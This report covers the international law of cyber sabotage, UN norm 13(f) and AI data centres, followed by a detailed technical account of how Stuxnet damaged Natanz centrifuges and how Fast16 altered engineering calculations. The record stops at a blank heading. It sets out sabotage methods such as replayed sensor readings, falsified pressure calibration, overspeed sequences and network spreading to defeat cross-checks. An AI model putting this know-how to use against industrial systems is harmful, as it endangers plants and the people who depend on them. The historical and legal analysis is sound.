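# Stuxnet, the UN norm against damaging critical infrastructure, and the protection of AI data centres

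## Background: cyber sabotage, international law and voluntary norms

Cyber sabotage is the use of computer code to damage a system or corrupt how it works. The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious code that damaged uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran and was discovered in 2010. In 2015 the UN Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), a small group appointed by states, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should use information and communications technology (ICT, the UN's term for what others call "cyber"). One of them, norm 13(f), says that states should not damage critical infrastructure, meaning the facilities and systems that a society depends on for essential services. Since then, data centres that train or run advanced AI models have also become valuable enough to attack. Whether a norm like 13(f) could protect them depends on a few technical distinctions and on how international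 rules become binding.

### Spying, disruption and sabotage

Sander (2019), in *The Sound of Silence*, distinguishes espionage, in which an intruder copies information and leaves the system working, from attack, in which the intruder alters, disrupts, degrades or destroys something. Copying a clinic's patient records without altering or deleting them is espionage. Attacks can be further divided into disruption and sabotage. Flooding a bank's website with traffic so that customers cannot log in is disruption, and service returns when the flood stops. Sabotage leaves something broken or wrong. It can be physical, as when an intruder changes the settings of a town's water pump so that it runs dry and burns out. It can also be computational, as when an intruder alters a formula in an engineer's spreadsheet so that it still gives an answer, but the beam comes out too thin.

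A break-in may look the same whether its purpose is spying or sabotage, so a power company that finds an intruder in its network may not know which it faces. Governments nonetheless treat spying differently. Sander recalls that after the theft of a huge number of personnel files from the US Office of Personnel Management, the country's intelligence chief, James Clapper, said "you have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did". Paul Ney, then the Defense Department's top lawyer, gave the official American view in a 2020 speech, *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*. He said that international law does not prohibit espionage as such, even when it involves some intrusion into foreign territory.

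### How code can break a machine

A cyberattack that causes physical damage usually does so through an industrial controller, a small dedicated computer that runs equipment such as valves and motors. In a water tank, for example, a sensor measures the water level, and the controller compares the reading with the level engineers have set and opens or closes a valve to correct any difference. It then repeats the cycle. The operator, who may be far away, monitors the tank only through numbers on a screen.

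An intruder can use each part of this arrangement to damage the plant. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) lists the main ways. The intruder can change commands or alarm thresholds so that equipment runs outside its limits. False readings can hide the change from the operators or lead them to take the wrong action. Interference with the protection system can remove the last safeguard, which would have shut the machine down. In the tank example, the valve stays open, the screen shows a normal level and no alarm sounds. The pump or turbine supplies the energy that destroys it, so the intruder needs no explosive.

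Older control systems were hard to reach because they were isolated from other networks and ran on specialised hardware and software. Plant owners have since adopted ordinary operating systems and network connections, which, as NIST notes, leaves the equipment much less isolated. NIST counts building automation among these control systems, which matters for data centres because their chips need constant power and cooling. An attacker could target either the calculations or the machinery that keeps the chips running.

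### Four legal thresholds

Most governments accept that international law applies to cyber sabotage but disagree about how. The *Handbook on Developing a National Position on International Law and Cyber Activities*, a 2025 guide from a partnership that includes NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn (CCDCOE), is for states that have yet to work out their position. The rules cover increasingly serious kinds of conduct.

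The most basic principle is sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers on it. The GGE wrote in 2015 that states must observe it in their use of ICTs, according to the text in *GGE recommendations on international law and norms of responsible State behavior*, a compilation by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Governments disagree about whether every unauthorised intrusion breaks international law. Ney saw no rule to that effect, and Britain's attorney general had taken a similar line in 2018. Dilma Rousseff, then Brazil's president, by contrast, called American electronic surveillance a breach of international law and an affront to national sovereignty. If Ney is right, a state that corrupts a foreign company's data without coercing anybody or breaking anything physical may have violated no rule of international law.

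The next rule, non-intervention, forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself, such as its political or economic system. The standard example is tampering with an election result, and the British attorney general added attacks on the working of Parliament or the stability of the financial system. Ney conceded that states have never agreed on exactly what the principle covers, even outside cyberspace.

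The use of force, which Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits, is a higher threshold. Ney's lawyers ask whether an operation causes injury or damage that would count as force if a missile or a mine had caused it. A wrecked turbine fits that test reasonably well, but a corrupted calculation does not, however serious the error, because there may be no physical damage to compare with a missile's.

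The most serious category is armed attack, which is the threshold for self-defence. Lawyers usually treat it as graver than a mere use of force, following the International Court of Justice, which in 1986 distinguished the gravest forms of force from the rest. Nobody has settled how grave the damage from a cyber operation must be to qualify. Estonia argued in 2019 that operations causing death, injury or destruction could qualify, and that a society's growing dependence on digital services makes serious harm easier to cause. The question seldom arises in practice because, as Sander observes, the vast majority of hostile cyber operations do not reach even the threshold for a use of force.

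### What a victim may do

A victim state may always protest. It may also respond with retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act such as breaking off diplomatic relations. It does not have to show that the other side broke any law to do this.

If the other state did break international law, the victim may take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts that the earlier wrong excuses. The national positions gathered in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures* largely agree on the limits. Countermeasures must aim to make the wrongdoer stop or repair the harm, not to punish it. They must be proportionate and temporary, and they may not amount to force. They need not be digital; the Czech Republic mentions trade embargoes. The victim should ordinarily demand an end to the wrong and give notice before acting, though several governments would drop the notice in urgent cases. Brazil, however, questions whether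 the rules are settled law and points to the worry that strong states will abuse countermeasures.

States disagree on whether allies may take countermeasures on behalf of an injured state. The answer may determine whether countermeasures are a real option for a small state without its own cyber forces. The legal scholar Delerue counts only six states that clearly support some form of countermeasure by a country that was not itself injured: Austria, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Ireland and Poland. France has rejected the idea.

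A state may also take countermeasures only in response to an unlawful act that has already begun. Austria has therefore said that the law of countermeasures cannot justify preventive steps, such as planting a "logic bomb" (code that lies dormant until something triggers it) in another state's networks before that state has done anything unlawful. A government that sabotages a rival's project because of what the project might produce needs another legal justification.

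A state may respond with force only to an actual or imminent armed attack, and the force must be necessary and proportionate. A state that suffers a use of force too slight to count as an armed attack is therefore limited to countermeasures that involve no force.

All the stronger responses depend on attribution, which means establishing which state was responsible. Sander distinguishes technical attribution, which finds the machines the operation came from, political attribution, which finds the people behind the machines, and legal attribution, which ties those people to a state. The GGE cautioned that an operation's apparent origin in a state's territory may not be enough to attribute it to that state, and that accusations should be substantiated. Canada holds that a victim needs reasonable grounds but does not have to publish evidence fit for a court. International tribunals tend to require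 a higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence". A state that retaliates against an innocent party may itself have broken the law.

Time pressure makes this harder. Ney thought the Defense Department was often unable to establish, in time to respond, both that an act was unlawful and which state had committed it. Countermeasures are unavailable in such cases. A victim may not even know that it has been attacked. When the centrifuges at Natanz began to fail, Iran could not at first tell whether the cause was an attack or its own staff's mistakes.

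### Treaties, custom and voluntary norms

A treaty binds the states that have consented to it. The UN Charter is one, but states have been reluctant to conclude treaties specifically on hostile cyber operations.

Customary international law forms without a signed treaty, from what states do and what they believe the law allows or requires. The UN's International Law Commission set out the tests in 2018 in its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*. States' practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, and they must follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. The Commission notes that rolling out a red carpet for visiting heads of state is a widespread practice but not customary law, because no one thinks the law requires it. No minimum period applies, though some time must pass, and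 the conduct of the states most concerned with the subject carries particular weight.

A rule can remain in force even when states violate it. If the violating state denies the act or claims that an exception covered it, that response tends to confirm the rule, because lawful conduct would need no excuse. Protests by other states also tend to confirm it, provided they call the act unlawful and not merely regrettable. Repeated conduct and repeated objection can become law in this way. Covert sabotage fits this process badly because a state that neither admits nor denies an operation offers no excuse for lawyers to interpret, and other states may not know whom to accuse.

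Global Partners Digital's *Unpacking the GGE's framework on responsible state behaviour* compares a voluntary norm to the expectation that passengers on public transport will give up a seat to someone who needs it. A passenger who stays seated meets with disapproval but isn't fined. The eleven norms of 2015 are voluntary in this sense, and they have wide backing. According to a guide to the norms from UNIDIR (2026), the General Assembly welcomed the experts' report containing them without a vote and called on states to be guided by it. States reaffirmed the earlier reports containing the norms in the 2025 final report of the UN Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which was open to every member state. Norms and international law became separate topics in the expert groups' negotiations after 2013, according to UNIDIR's companion guide on international law (2026).

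Because the voluntary norms are separate from law, a breach of one does not by itself entitle the victim to take countermeasures, which require a breach of law. According to the Commission, practice that states feel legally free to abandon also does not contribute to custom, so a government could respect norm 13(f) for decades, out of prudence or courtesy, without helping to make it customary law.

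The norms still matter. States can turn them into binding rules later, and Ney described them as important political commitments that his lawyers take into account, although he admitted that working them into the planning of individual operations "remains a work in progress". According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber norms*, some governments want the existing norms carried out properly while others want binding obligations, and the debate has moved to the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN forum that succeeded the working group.

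### What silence proves

Most states do not comment on most of what other states do. Occasionally their silence counts in law as acceptance, which lawyers call acquiescence. The Commission sets three conditions for this. The silent state must have known of the conduct, or the conduct must have been so public that the state can hardly have missed it. The state must also have had the time and ability to respond. Finally, the circumstances must have called for a response, typically because the conduct harmed that state's own interests.

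Even outside cyberspace, these conditions are hard to apply. In *Silence and the Use of Force in International Law*, Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) catalogued more than 400 self-defence notices that governments had sent to the UN Security Council by the end of 2018. They found that other member states do not routinely learn of these notices, and concluded that no amount of silence has clear legal force on its own. They also noticed that scholars who rely on silence mostly use it to support wider rights to use force.

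Sander lists several further reasons why victims of cyber operations keep quiet. They may lack evidence, or they may not want to reveal what they can detect, publicise a loss they cannot avenge, or start an escalation. Powerful states also face what the legal scholar Kubo Mačák, whom Sander quotes, calls a "glass house dilemma", because they want strict rules to protect their own networks and loose ones for their operations abroad. So even when a state publicly accuses another, it may not make a legal claim. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on the film company Sony Pictures, President Obama called it "cyber vandalism", a phrase with no clear legal meaning.

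This makes it risky to read silence as consent. Ney drew a more modest inference that is harder to rebut. He argued that because many states have said nothing about countless publicly known intrusions, nobody can claim that states have agreed on a general prohibition of such operations. On this reasoning, silence keeps a prohibition from forming but doesn't grant permission. The distinction makes little practical difference to a government that wants to act below the level of force and coercion.

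### The question of AI data centres

A government has a motive to slow a rival's AI development if it expects advanced AI to give the rival a decisive lead, or fears the rival will lose control of it. Much of that development depends on large data centres full of specialised chips. Under a 2025 proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states would threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to deter any of them from seizing AI dominance.

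The working group's 2025 report noted the need to keep AI systems and their training data secure, according to IISD, a sustainable-development institute that follows UN negotiations. A voluntary norm might help protect the data centres themselves if governments counted them as critical infrastructure and objected, in legal terms, whenever someone attacked one. But it could also make them less secure. Once states agree that certain facilities are off limits, an attacker can argue that attacking others is allowed, and if attacks on the protected ones pass without protest, later attackers can cite them as precedent.

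## The attack on Natanz: how Stuxnet worked and what it achieved

The underground plant at Natanz held thousands of centrifuges. Stuxnet used most of the methods on NIST's list against them, and its first version attacked them through the plant's own protection system. Analysts have largely agreed since about 2013 on how the code worked, but they still disagree about how much damage it did and whether that damage slowed Iran's nuclear programme at all.

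### Fragile machines and the system that protected them

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. Nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. To raise the share of uranium-235, operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into a centrifuge, where a tall, thin-walled rotor spins about a thousand times a second. The heavier molecules concentrate near the wall, and a pipe draws off the gas nearer the middle, which is slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge raises the share very little, so engineers connect many. Centrifuges that share the same pipes form a stage. Each stage passes its richer gas forward and its poorer gas back, and the whole chain is called a cascade. At Natanz, a cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages, and fresh gas entered at the tenth.

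Those figures come from *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) by the German control-systems specialist Ralph Langner, one of the most detailed public analyses of the attack. The IR-1 centrifuge is based on a European design that the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan stole, and Iran never got it to run reliably. Langner thinks Iran lowered the gas pressure to spare the rotors, and so got at best half the output the design allowed. But Iran could build IR-1s faster than they broke, so it made up for their poor quality by using more of them.

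The centrifuges at Natanz broke often, so each had three fast-acting valves and a vibration sensor. When a rotor began to shake, the protection system closed the valves to isolate that machine, because a crashing rotor releases a pulse of hot gas that can wreck the next machines along the pipe. Staff could then replace the centrifuge while the rest of the cascade kept running.

This solution created a second problem. If several machines in one stage shut down before anyone replaced them, gas built up in those that remained, and centrifuges tolerate very little extra pressure. Iran's engineers therefore gave every stage an exhaust valve, which released gas into a dump tank when the pressure rose too high. Langner believes Iran could not have sustained enrichment without the protection system. The plant's staff do not seem to have been embarrassed by the breakages, since press photographs of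 President Ahmadinejad's visit in 2008 include a control-room screen that shows two centrifuges out of service.

Natanz was a convenient target for sabotage because the centrifuge rotors were always close to failing, the staff expected them to fail, and computers already controlled the valves that could cut off a cascade's gas supply or block its outflow.

### From a laptop to a rotor

Langner divides the attack into three layers. The code used the first layer, ordinary Windows computers, only to spread. In the second, the industrial controllers, it changed what the equipment did. The damage occurred in the third layer, which consists of valves, motors and rotors.

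The control equipment at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so somebody had to carry the code in. Engineers program controllers from laptops, and an infected laptop could pass the code to a controller when an engineer connected the two. The code first checked whether the controller model and the attached equipment matched the target. If they did not, it left the controller alone.

Once in place, the code was hard to find or remove. The journalist Kim Zetter, who wrote a book about Stuxnet, explained why in testimony to Congress, printed in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Fully Operational* (2025). If engineers at Natanz inspected the program on a controller, the infected laptop removed the malicious part before displaying it. If they wiped the controller and loaded a clean program, the laptop added the malicious part again.

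Langner emphasises that the attackers must have planned in the reverse order of the infection. They first had to learn how an IR-1 rotor breaks, then choose which controller to take over, and then find a way in through Windows. He also points out that at the controller level they used functions that Siemens, the manufacturer, had built in on purpose, rather than a programming error, so the company could not remove the weakness with a quick software update.

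### Closing the valves

In 2007 somebody uploaded a file to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malicious code. No antivirus company understood it then. The American security company Symantec later identified it as an early version of Stuxnet that attacked the valves. In *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013), the Institute for Science and International Security, a think tank that follows nuclear programmes, worked out its effect on a cascade. This version was apparently active by late 2007, while Iran was still setting up its first module, a block of 18 cascades.

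At first it did nothing visible. The code sat between the controller's normal program and the sensors and valves, and passed signals both ways unchanged. When conditions in the plant met certain criteria, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop. The screens in the control room and the automatic alarms both received the recording. The normal program kept running on these false inputs, but its commands no longer reached the valves. (Zetter describes a longer preparation, in which the code recorded normal operation for 30 days.)

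The code then closed the three valves on each of 110 machines in a 164-machine cascade. Gas continued to enter through the feed stage, and the 54 machines still open had to take all of it. The exhaust valves should have relieved the pressure. Langner thinks the code falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors, so that every reading counted as normal and the exhaust valves stayed shut.

The Institute estimated that one attack could destroy up to 30 machines, or 18 per cent of a cascade, if the machines in the feed stage survived, as it thought likely. The danger was that gas would solidify on the rotor wall, where an uneven crust can unbalance a spinning rotor and throw it against its casing. At around room temperature, uranium hexafluoride turns solid at about 130 torr (one torr is 1/760 of atmospheric pressure). Gas at the rotor wall of an IR-1 is normally at about 20 to 30 torr. The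 attack ended once the pressure near the feed stage reached five times its normal value, which would be 100 to 150 torr at the wall, around the point where the gas would begin to solidify.

The code attacked only six of a module's 18 cascades. The Institute found the reason unclear, but one of these controllers could handle six cascades, so the attackers may have needed only one.

Langner reads the pressure limit as a sign that the attackers meant to strain the rotors, so that many would break early and at apparently random times. They could have let the pressure keep rising until the gas solidified in hundreds of machines at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily.

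It is unclear whether the attack worked. Up to 20 per cent of the centrifuges crashed during the plant's first phase, close to the Institute's figure of 18 per cent, and enrichment per machine dropped sharply between late 2008 and early 2009. But Iran was starting up a difficult plant with little experience, and the Institute acknowledges that incompetent operation could also explain the crashes. Nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers carried the code.

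### Changing the speed

In 2009 the attackers switched to a cruder method. Their new code took over a smaller type of controller, which set the speed of the 164 motors in each cascade through frequency converters. These are power supplies that make a motor turn faster or slower by changing the frequency of the current.

The frequencies in Stuxnet's code are among the best evidence that Natanz was the target. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), an Institute report by Albright, Brannan and Walrond, reports them. One was 1,064 hertz, or turns per second, the exact figure that an official from a government that followed Iran's programme had given the Institute in 2008 as the IR-1's nominal speed. The other was a maximum of 1,410 hertz.

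The speed of the rotor's wall is the rotor's circumference multiplied by the number of turns per second. The published figures imply a radius of about five centimetres, which gives 334 metres per second at 1,064 hertz and 443 at 1,410. The IR-1's aluminium rotor can withstand roughly 440 to 450 metres per second, so the attack sequence would have taken it to about its maximum speed.

The stress in a thin spinning cylinder depends on the square of the wall speed:

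stress = density × (wall speed)²

Stress rises with the square of the speed, so increasing the frequency from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz, a factor of 1.325, raises the stress by about 76 per cent. In practice the increase may have been larger. An official close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body whose inspectors monitored the plant, told the Institute that Iran often ran its machines at only 1,007 hertz to reduce breakages. From that frequency, the stress would nearly double.

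The first sequence raised the speed for 15 minutes and then restored it. About 27 days later, a second sequence commanded the motors to slow to 2 hertz, almost a standstill, and then return to 1,064 hertz, which took 50 minutes. After another 27 days, the cycle began again. Slowing the IR-1 is dangerous because it normally runs above several critical speeds, and the rotor vibrates and can break each time it passes through one. According to Zetter, running slowly also let the separated gas mix again, which undid part of the enrichment.

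The code commanded larger changes in speed than the rotors probably made. A heavy rotor takes time to change speed, and Albright and colleagues doubted that it could reach 1,410 hertz in 15 minutes, though it might still spin fast enough to break. The slowdown might reduce its speed by less than 200 hertz in 50 minutes. Albright and colleagues also could not confirm that the plant used the two makes of frequency converter that the code checked for, one Finnish and one Iranian, and the inspectors did not know which makes Iran had installed.

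Accounts of what the operators saw also differ. Zetter told Congress that the code replayed recorded readings in this attack too. Langner calls that the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet, and says the smaller controller could not have done it. On his account, the code suspended the controller's normal program. The screens took their speed readings from the controller's memory, which only the normal program updated, so they kept showing the last value from before the attack. Since the speed hardly ever changed, the frozen value looked right. The code also switched off the frequency converters' own warnings. Langner's version is probably correct, because it is simpler and fits what the controller could do. He adds that anyone in the hall who took off their ear protection should have heard the machines change pitch.

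Analysts also disagree about the purpose of the change. The Institute thinks the attackers switched because closing valves did not destroy enough centrifuges. Langner believes they still wanted gradual wear, and notes that they left the protection system running during the speed attack, although they already had the code to disable it. The two views are partly compatible, since the attackers could have wanted to break more rotors than before and still have wanted the failures to look like bad luck.

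### How it spread and who found it

The 2007 version could hardly spread by itself, so somebody had to install it on an engineer's computer or hand over an infected project file on a USB stick. The 2009 version copied itself through USB sticks and local networks, and later releases also exploited further unpatched flaws in Windows and used security certificates stolen from two companies. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who worked on the controllers and needed code that could reach the controllers by itself.

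Every copy of Stuxnet kept a record of the computers it had passed through. Symantec's engineers used these records in the *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) to trace 12,000 infections back to ten starting points in five organisations, all of which had a presence in Iran. The attackers infected these organisations in June and July 2009 and again between March and May 2010. In one case, the code reached the first computer only 12 hours after they finished it.

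The infected organisations probably included contractors. Langner thinks contractors carried Stuxnet to their other customers, such as a cement plant, and that it then spread to other contractors and, through private network links, to other countries. He rejects the popular story that Stuxnet escaped from Natanz through a programming error, when an engineer's laptop caught it from a controller and later connected to the internet. He says this is impossible because an infected controller did not hold the part of the code that spreads between computers.

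By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 60 per cent of them in Iran and the rest in more than 150 countries. Zetter puts the number in the millions. Symantec's figure is a minimum, because it could count only machines that contacted the attackers' servers over the internet, but it is the only figure with a published method. The destructive part of the code stayed inactive on computers that did not match the target, though their owners still had to find and remove the code. Falliere and colleagues described these infections as collateral damage that the attackers may have considered necessary.

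The attackers also could not recall the code. Langner found nothing in it that would have let them disable an infected controller remotely. They could only stop sending out new versions, and they lost contact altogether in August 2010, when Iran blocked traffic to their servers.

VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, reported the code on 17 June 2010 after noticing that it spread by exploiting a flaw in how Windows handles shortcut icons. Symantec's timeline shows that the attackers added this exploit only in March 2010. The worst damage in the inspectors' reports had already happened by then, so the more aggressive version that exposed the operation did not cause that damage.

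### What the inspectors recorded

IAEA inspectors counted the centrifuges at Natanz about every three months while checking whether Iran was diverting uranium. They were not investigating sabotage, but their reports are the best public evidence of the damage.

In November 2009 Iran had 8,692 centrifuges installed at the plant, more than ever before. Most of the trouble was in the second module, A26. The table combines the Institute's summary of the inspections with monthly production figures for the whole plant from *The Pleasures of Self-Deception* (2011), by the nuclear analyst Gregory Jones.

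| Inspection | A26 cascades enriching | A26 cascades spinning without gas | A26 cascades with machines disconnected | Plant output in preceding period (kg of enriched uranium a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around June 2009 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 53 |
| August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 57 |
| November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 57 |
| End of January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 | 78 |

The IAEA (2010) wrote only that Iran had disconnected "a number of centrifuges" in the 11 cascades, which held 1,804 centrifuges in total. The Institute concluded that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at the plant, roughly six cascades' worth, and inferred that they had broken. Warrick (2011) reported in *Iran's Natanz nuclear facility recovered quickly from Stuxnet cyberattack* that UN surveillance cameras filmed workers carrying many crates of broken equipment out of the plant.

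Some of these centrifuges would have broken anyway. Officials close to the IAEA put the usual failure rate at up to ten per cent a year, which for 8,692 machines is about 870 a year, or some 220 in three months. If Iran replaced 1,000 machines in about three months, the rate was between four and five times the normal maximum. If it took six months, the period Warrick gives for the removals, the rate was a little over twice the maximum. Both rates are unusual, but a bad batch of parts would explain the lower one much more easily.

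The Institute considered that Iran might have built A26 from poorly made components. But the first module, A24, ran fairly well, and poor manufacture would not explain why the A26 machines lasted for months before failing together. The timing fits Stuxnet better, since the 2009 infections began in late June and the number of A26 cascades enriching uranium fell between June and August. Albright and colleagues nonetheless called Stuxnet only a "reasonable explanation", and no inspector has published a finding that Stuxnet broke any particular machine. Iran's president conceded, however, that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

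The table shows that production rose as Iran took centrifuges out, partly because the machines removed that winter were probably producing nothing at the time. Iran was using fewer than half of its centrifuges. At the end of January 2010, it was feeding gas to 23 cascades, or 3,772 machines, out of more than 8,000. In November, A26 already had 12 cascades spinning without gas, and the 11 with disconnected machines seem to have been among them. The cascades still in use also performed better, for reasons that are not clear from the inspectors' figures.

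Natanz took about a year to recover. In August 2010 six cascades in A26 were still out of action, and in November Iran briefly halted enrichment at the plant without giving a reason. By 20 February 2011, according to the IAEA (2011), Iran had installed 53 cascades. At 164 machines each, that is 8,692 machines, the same number as at the peak in November 2009.

### Did Stuxnet delay Iran?

Early estimates of the delay were large. The Russian security company Kaspersky Lab suggested that Stuxnet might have set Iran back five years or more. American officials said in 2010 that technical problems had left Iran three to five years from a weapon, and journalists connected this with the newly discovered code. Langner estimated the delay at two years but gave no calculation.

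Jones checked the official figure against the inspectors' counts. The number of cascades in operation fell from 30 in May 2009 to 23 or 24 for most of 2010, a drop of 20 to 23 per cent that lasted about 18 months. If output had fallen in proportion, Iran would have lost about four months' production. Instead, output rose from 57 kilograms a month in the autumn of 2009 to about 80 through most of 2010 and 91 by October 2010, because each centrifuge enriched about 75 per cent more. Jones concluded that talk of a serious delay was self-deception that spared Washington from admitting its policy had failed.

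His figures rule out a delay of several years but not a shorter one, because output could rise and still be lower than it would have been without the attack. In early 2010 some 24 cascades were producing about 80 kilograms a month, or a little over three kilograms each. Six more cascades working equally well would have added about 20 kilograms a month, or 180 kilograms over the nine months or so before Iran began bringing cascades back. That is a little more than two months' production. This rough estimate assumes that Stuxnet was the only reason those cascades stood idle and that they would have performed as well as the rest. Both assumptions probably make the estimated loss too high.

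The Institute itself ended up close to this position. Its February 2011 update called the effect of the attack "significant", according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), but a draft that Warrick quoted said that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion and did not "even delay the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium". The update also argued, in a passage quoted by the Iran Times, that Iran could not buy key materials freely and might have been approaching the limit of how many IR-1s it could build, which would make each lost machine matter more. That is plausible, but the plant's return to full size within about a year suggests that Iran had not yet reached the limit.

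Two academic studies in 2013 were more sceptical. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, judged the evidence of damage "circumstantial and inconclusive" and found the 2009 version neither very effective nor well timed. She allowed that growth might have been faster without it, but she found no setback in the inspectors' figures. She also argued that the attack may have helped Iran. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?* summarises her reasons, which were that Iran learned to protect its plants better and that foreign governments relaxed because they believed the programme was in trouble. The first reason is easy to accept, but the second depends on what governments would have done otherwise, which cannot be determined from production figures.

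In the journal *Security Studies* the same year, the political scientist Jon Lindsay accepted that Stuxnet had disrupted enrichment but rejected the idea that it had overturned the balance between strong and weak states. In a passage quoted by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, he wrote that Stuxnet produced "only a temporary slow-down" at best. Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Lindsay's main argument was that turning code into a weapon that breaks a particular machine is so complicated that such weapons mostly add a little to the power of states that are already strong.

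The scale of the preparations supports him. Symantec guessed that the later code alone took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Langner is certain that the attackers also tested it on a working IR-1 cascade filled with uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond differently. Few organisations could build such a cascade. *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (Slayton, 2017) weighs the costs and benefits of Stuxnet and likewise finds that attackers lose much of their advantage when they attack physical equipment instead of information.

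Langner draws the opposite lesson for other targets. Stuxnet was expensive, he argues, because Natanz was unique and the attackers insisted on staying hidden. Power stations and chemical plants use standard equipment from a few suppliers, and an attacker who does not mind being caught can skip most of the precautions. His argument limits how far Lindsay's account of Natanz applies to other targets, but does not contradict it.

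Production may be the wrong measure of Stuxnet's success. Langner thinks the attackers wanted Iran's engineers to lose confidence in their own plant, and Zetter says the aim was to buy time for diplomacy. Both effects are hard to test. Inspection reports do not record, for example, the months an engineer loses looking for a fault that does not exist. On the public evidence, Stuxnet probably broke several hundred centrifuges that would not otherwise have failed, and delayed Iran's production by a couple of months at most.

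### Who was behind it

The code suggested from the beginning that a state had made it. Its makers knew the layout of the cascades, how the exhaust valves worked and apparently the make of the frequency converters, which even the inspectors did not know. That narrows the suspects to governments with good intelligence inside Iran's programme, but it does not identify any particular government.

Journalists identified the attackers. In January 2011 the *New York Times* reported that Israel had tested the code. On 1 June 2012 its reporter David Sanger described a joint American and Israeli campaign called Olympic Games, which President Obama had ordered to be stepped up. Sanger relied largely on anonymous officials. Langner guessed that there were five to ten of them and thought they sounded proud of the operation, which suggests they did not regard it as a failure.

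Neither government has officially acknowledged the attack. At a US House subcommittee hearing in July 2025 to mark 15 years since the discovery of Stuxnet, the chairman said in his opening statement that it "was used against Iran's nuclear program" but did not say by whom. CyberScoop, an American news site, attributed the operation to the two governments "according to independent reports" when it announced the hearing. Most specialists accept this attribution, and it is very likely right. In Sander's terms the attribution is political, and no state has presented evidence for a legal one.

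In January 2024, the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai, had brought the code into Natanz in 2007. The newspaper had investigated for two years and spoken to dozens of people, including 19 from the Dutch intelligence services, according to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch engineer carried out Iranian nuclear sabotage* (2024). Dutch intelligence had recruited van Sabben in 2005 (Aksunger, *Dutch National Sabotaged Nuclear Facility in Iran*, 2024). He died in a motorcycle accident about two years after the operation, before anyone had discovered Stuxnet.

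The report is well sourced for a story about a secret operation, but it corrects the same newspaper's 2019 report, which had pointed to an Iranian engineer. How van Sabben carried the code remains unclear, and IO+'s *Operation Stuxnet* mentions a USB stick and a water pump as possibilities. Summaries of the story also tend to overstate his role. DutchNews.nl wrote that the code brought Iran's nuclear programme to a halt, which it did not, and IO+ links his visit to the loss of nearly a thousand centrifuges. But a delivery in 2007 would have involved the version that closed valves, while the centrifuges that Iran removed in the winter of 2009 fit the later version, which arrived through the five infected organisations.

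Even if the report is correct, the extent of Dutch involvement remains unclear. According to Cyber Daily's *Dutch engineer revealed as Stuxnet agent* (2024), neither van Sabben nor the Dutch service knew the details of the operation or what the code was for, and *de Volkskrant* wrote that the Dutch government did not know about the sabotage. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* disputes that the services acted on their own. The Dutch debate is about whether the services properly informed ministers and parliament, and so whether the Netherlands knowingly helped sabotage another country's plant or lent its allies an agent without asking what they wanted him for.

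## Fast16: corrupting nuclear weapons calculations

Stuxnet broke centrifuges and used false readings to hide the cause. Fast16, malicious code built in 2005, altered the results of engineering software without breaking any machine, and the computers and programs appeared to work normally. Hardly anyone knew what it did until April 2026, when Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade and Vitaly Kamluk presented it at a security conference in Singapore. They gave the details in *fast16* (2026), published by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the American security company SentinelOne.

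### How the code changed the arithmetic

Windows runs a program by copying its file from disk into memory, and Fast16 intercepted this step. When Windows read a program file, Fast16 first looked for a label left by Intel's compiler, which turns a programmer's code into machine instructions. It then searched the program for particular sequences of instructions, using a table of 101 matching rules. When it found a match, it changed the copy in memory but not the file on disk.

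Most of the changes only redirected the program to the attackers' own instructions, but one inserted block scaled the numbers in three of the program's internal lists. To find out which programs the attackers targeted, SentinelLABS ran the rules against a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more rules. The best candidates were LS-DYNA, an American program that simulates crashes and explosions; PKPM, a Chinese program for designing buildings; and MOHID, a Portuguese program that models water flow.

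An engineer who distrusts a result will probably repeat the calculation on another computer. Fast16 could defeat this check because it used weak or default administrator passwords to copy itself to other Windows machines on the same network. Unless the second computer was outside that network, it would make the same error and seem to confirm the first result. The code was also designed to stay within the local network, which made it less likely to be exposed the way Stuxnet was.

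In April nobody could say what the altered numbers represented. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine* (2026), an independent analysis published within days, worked out how the code changed them. It left small values unaltered, reduced larger ones linearly, and returned a fixed value beyond a certain point. Reversemode could not identify the physical process, but guessed that the attackers wanted a material to look stronger than it was.

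### Simulated explosions

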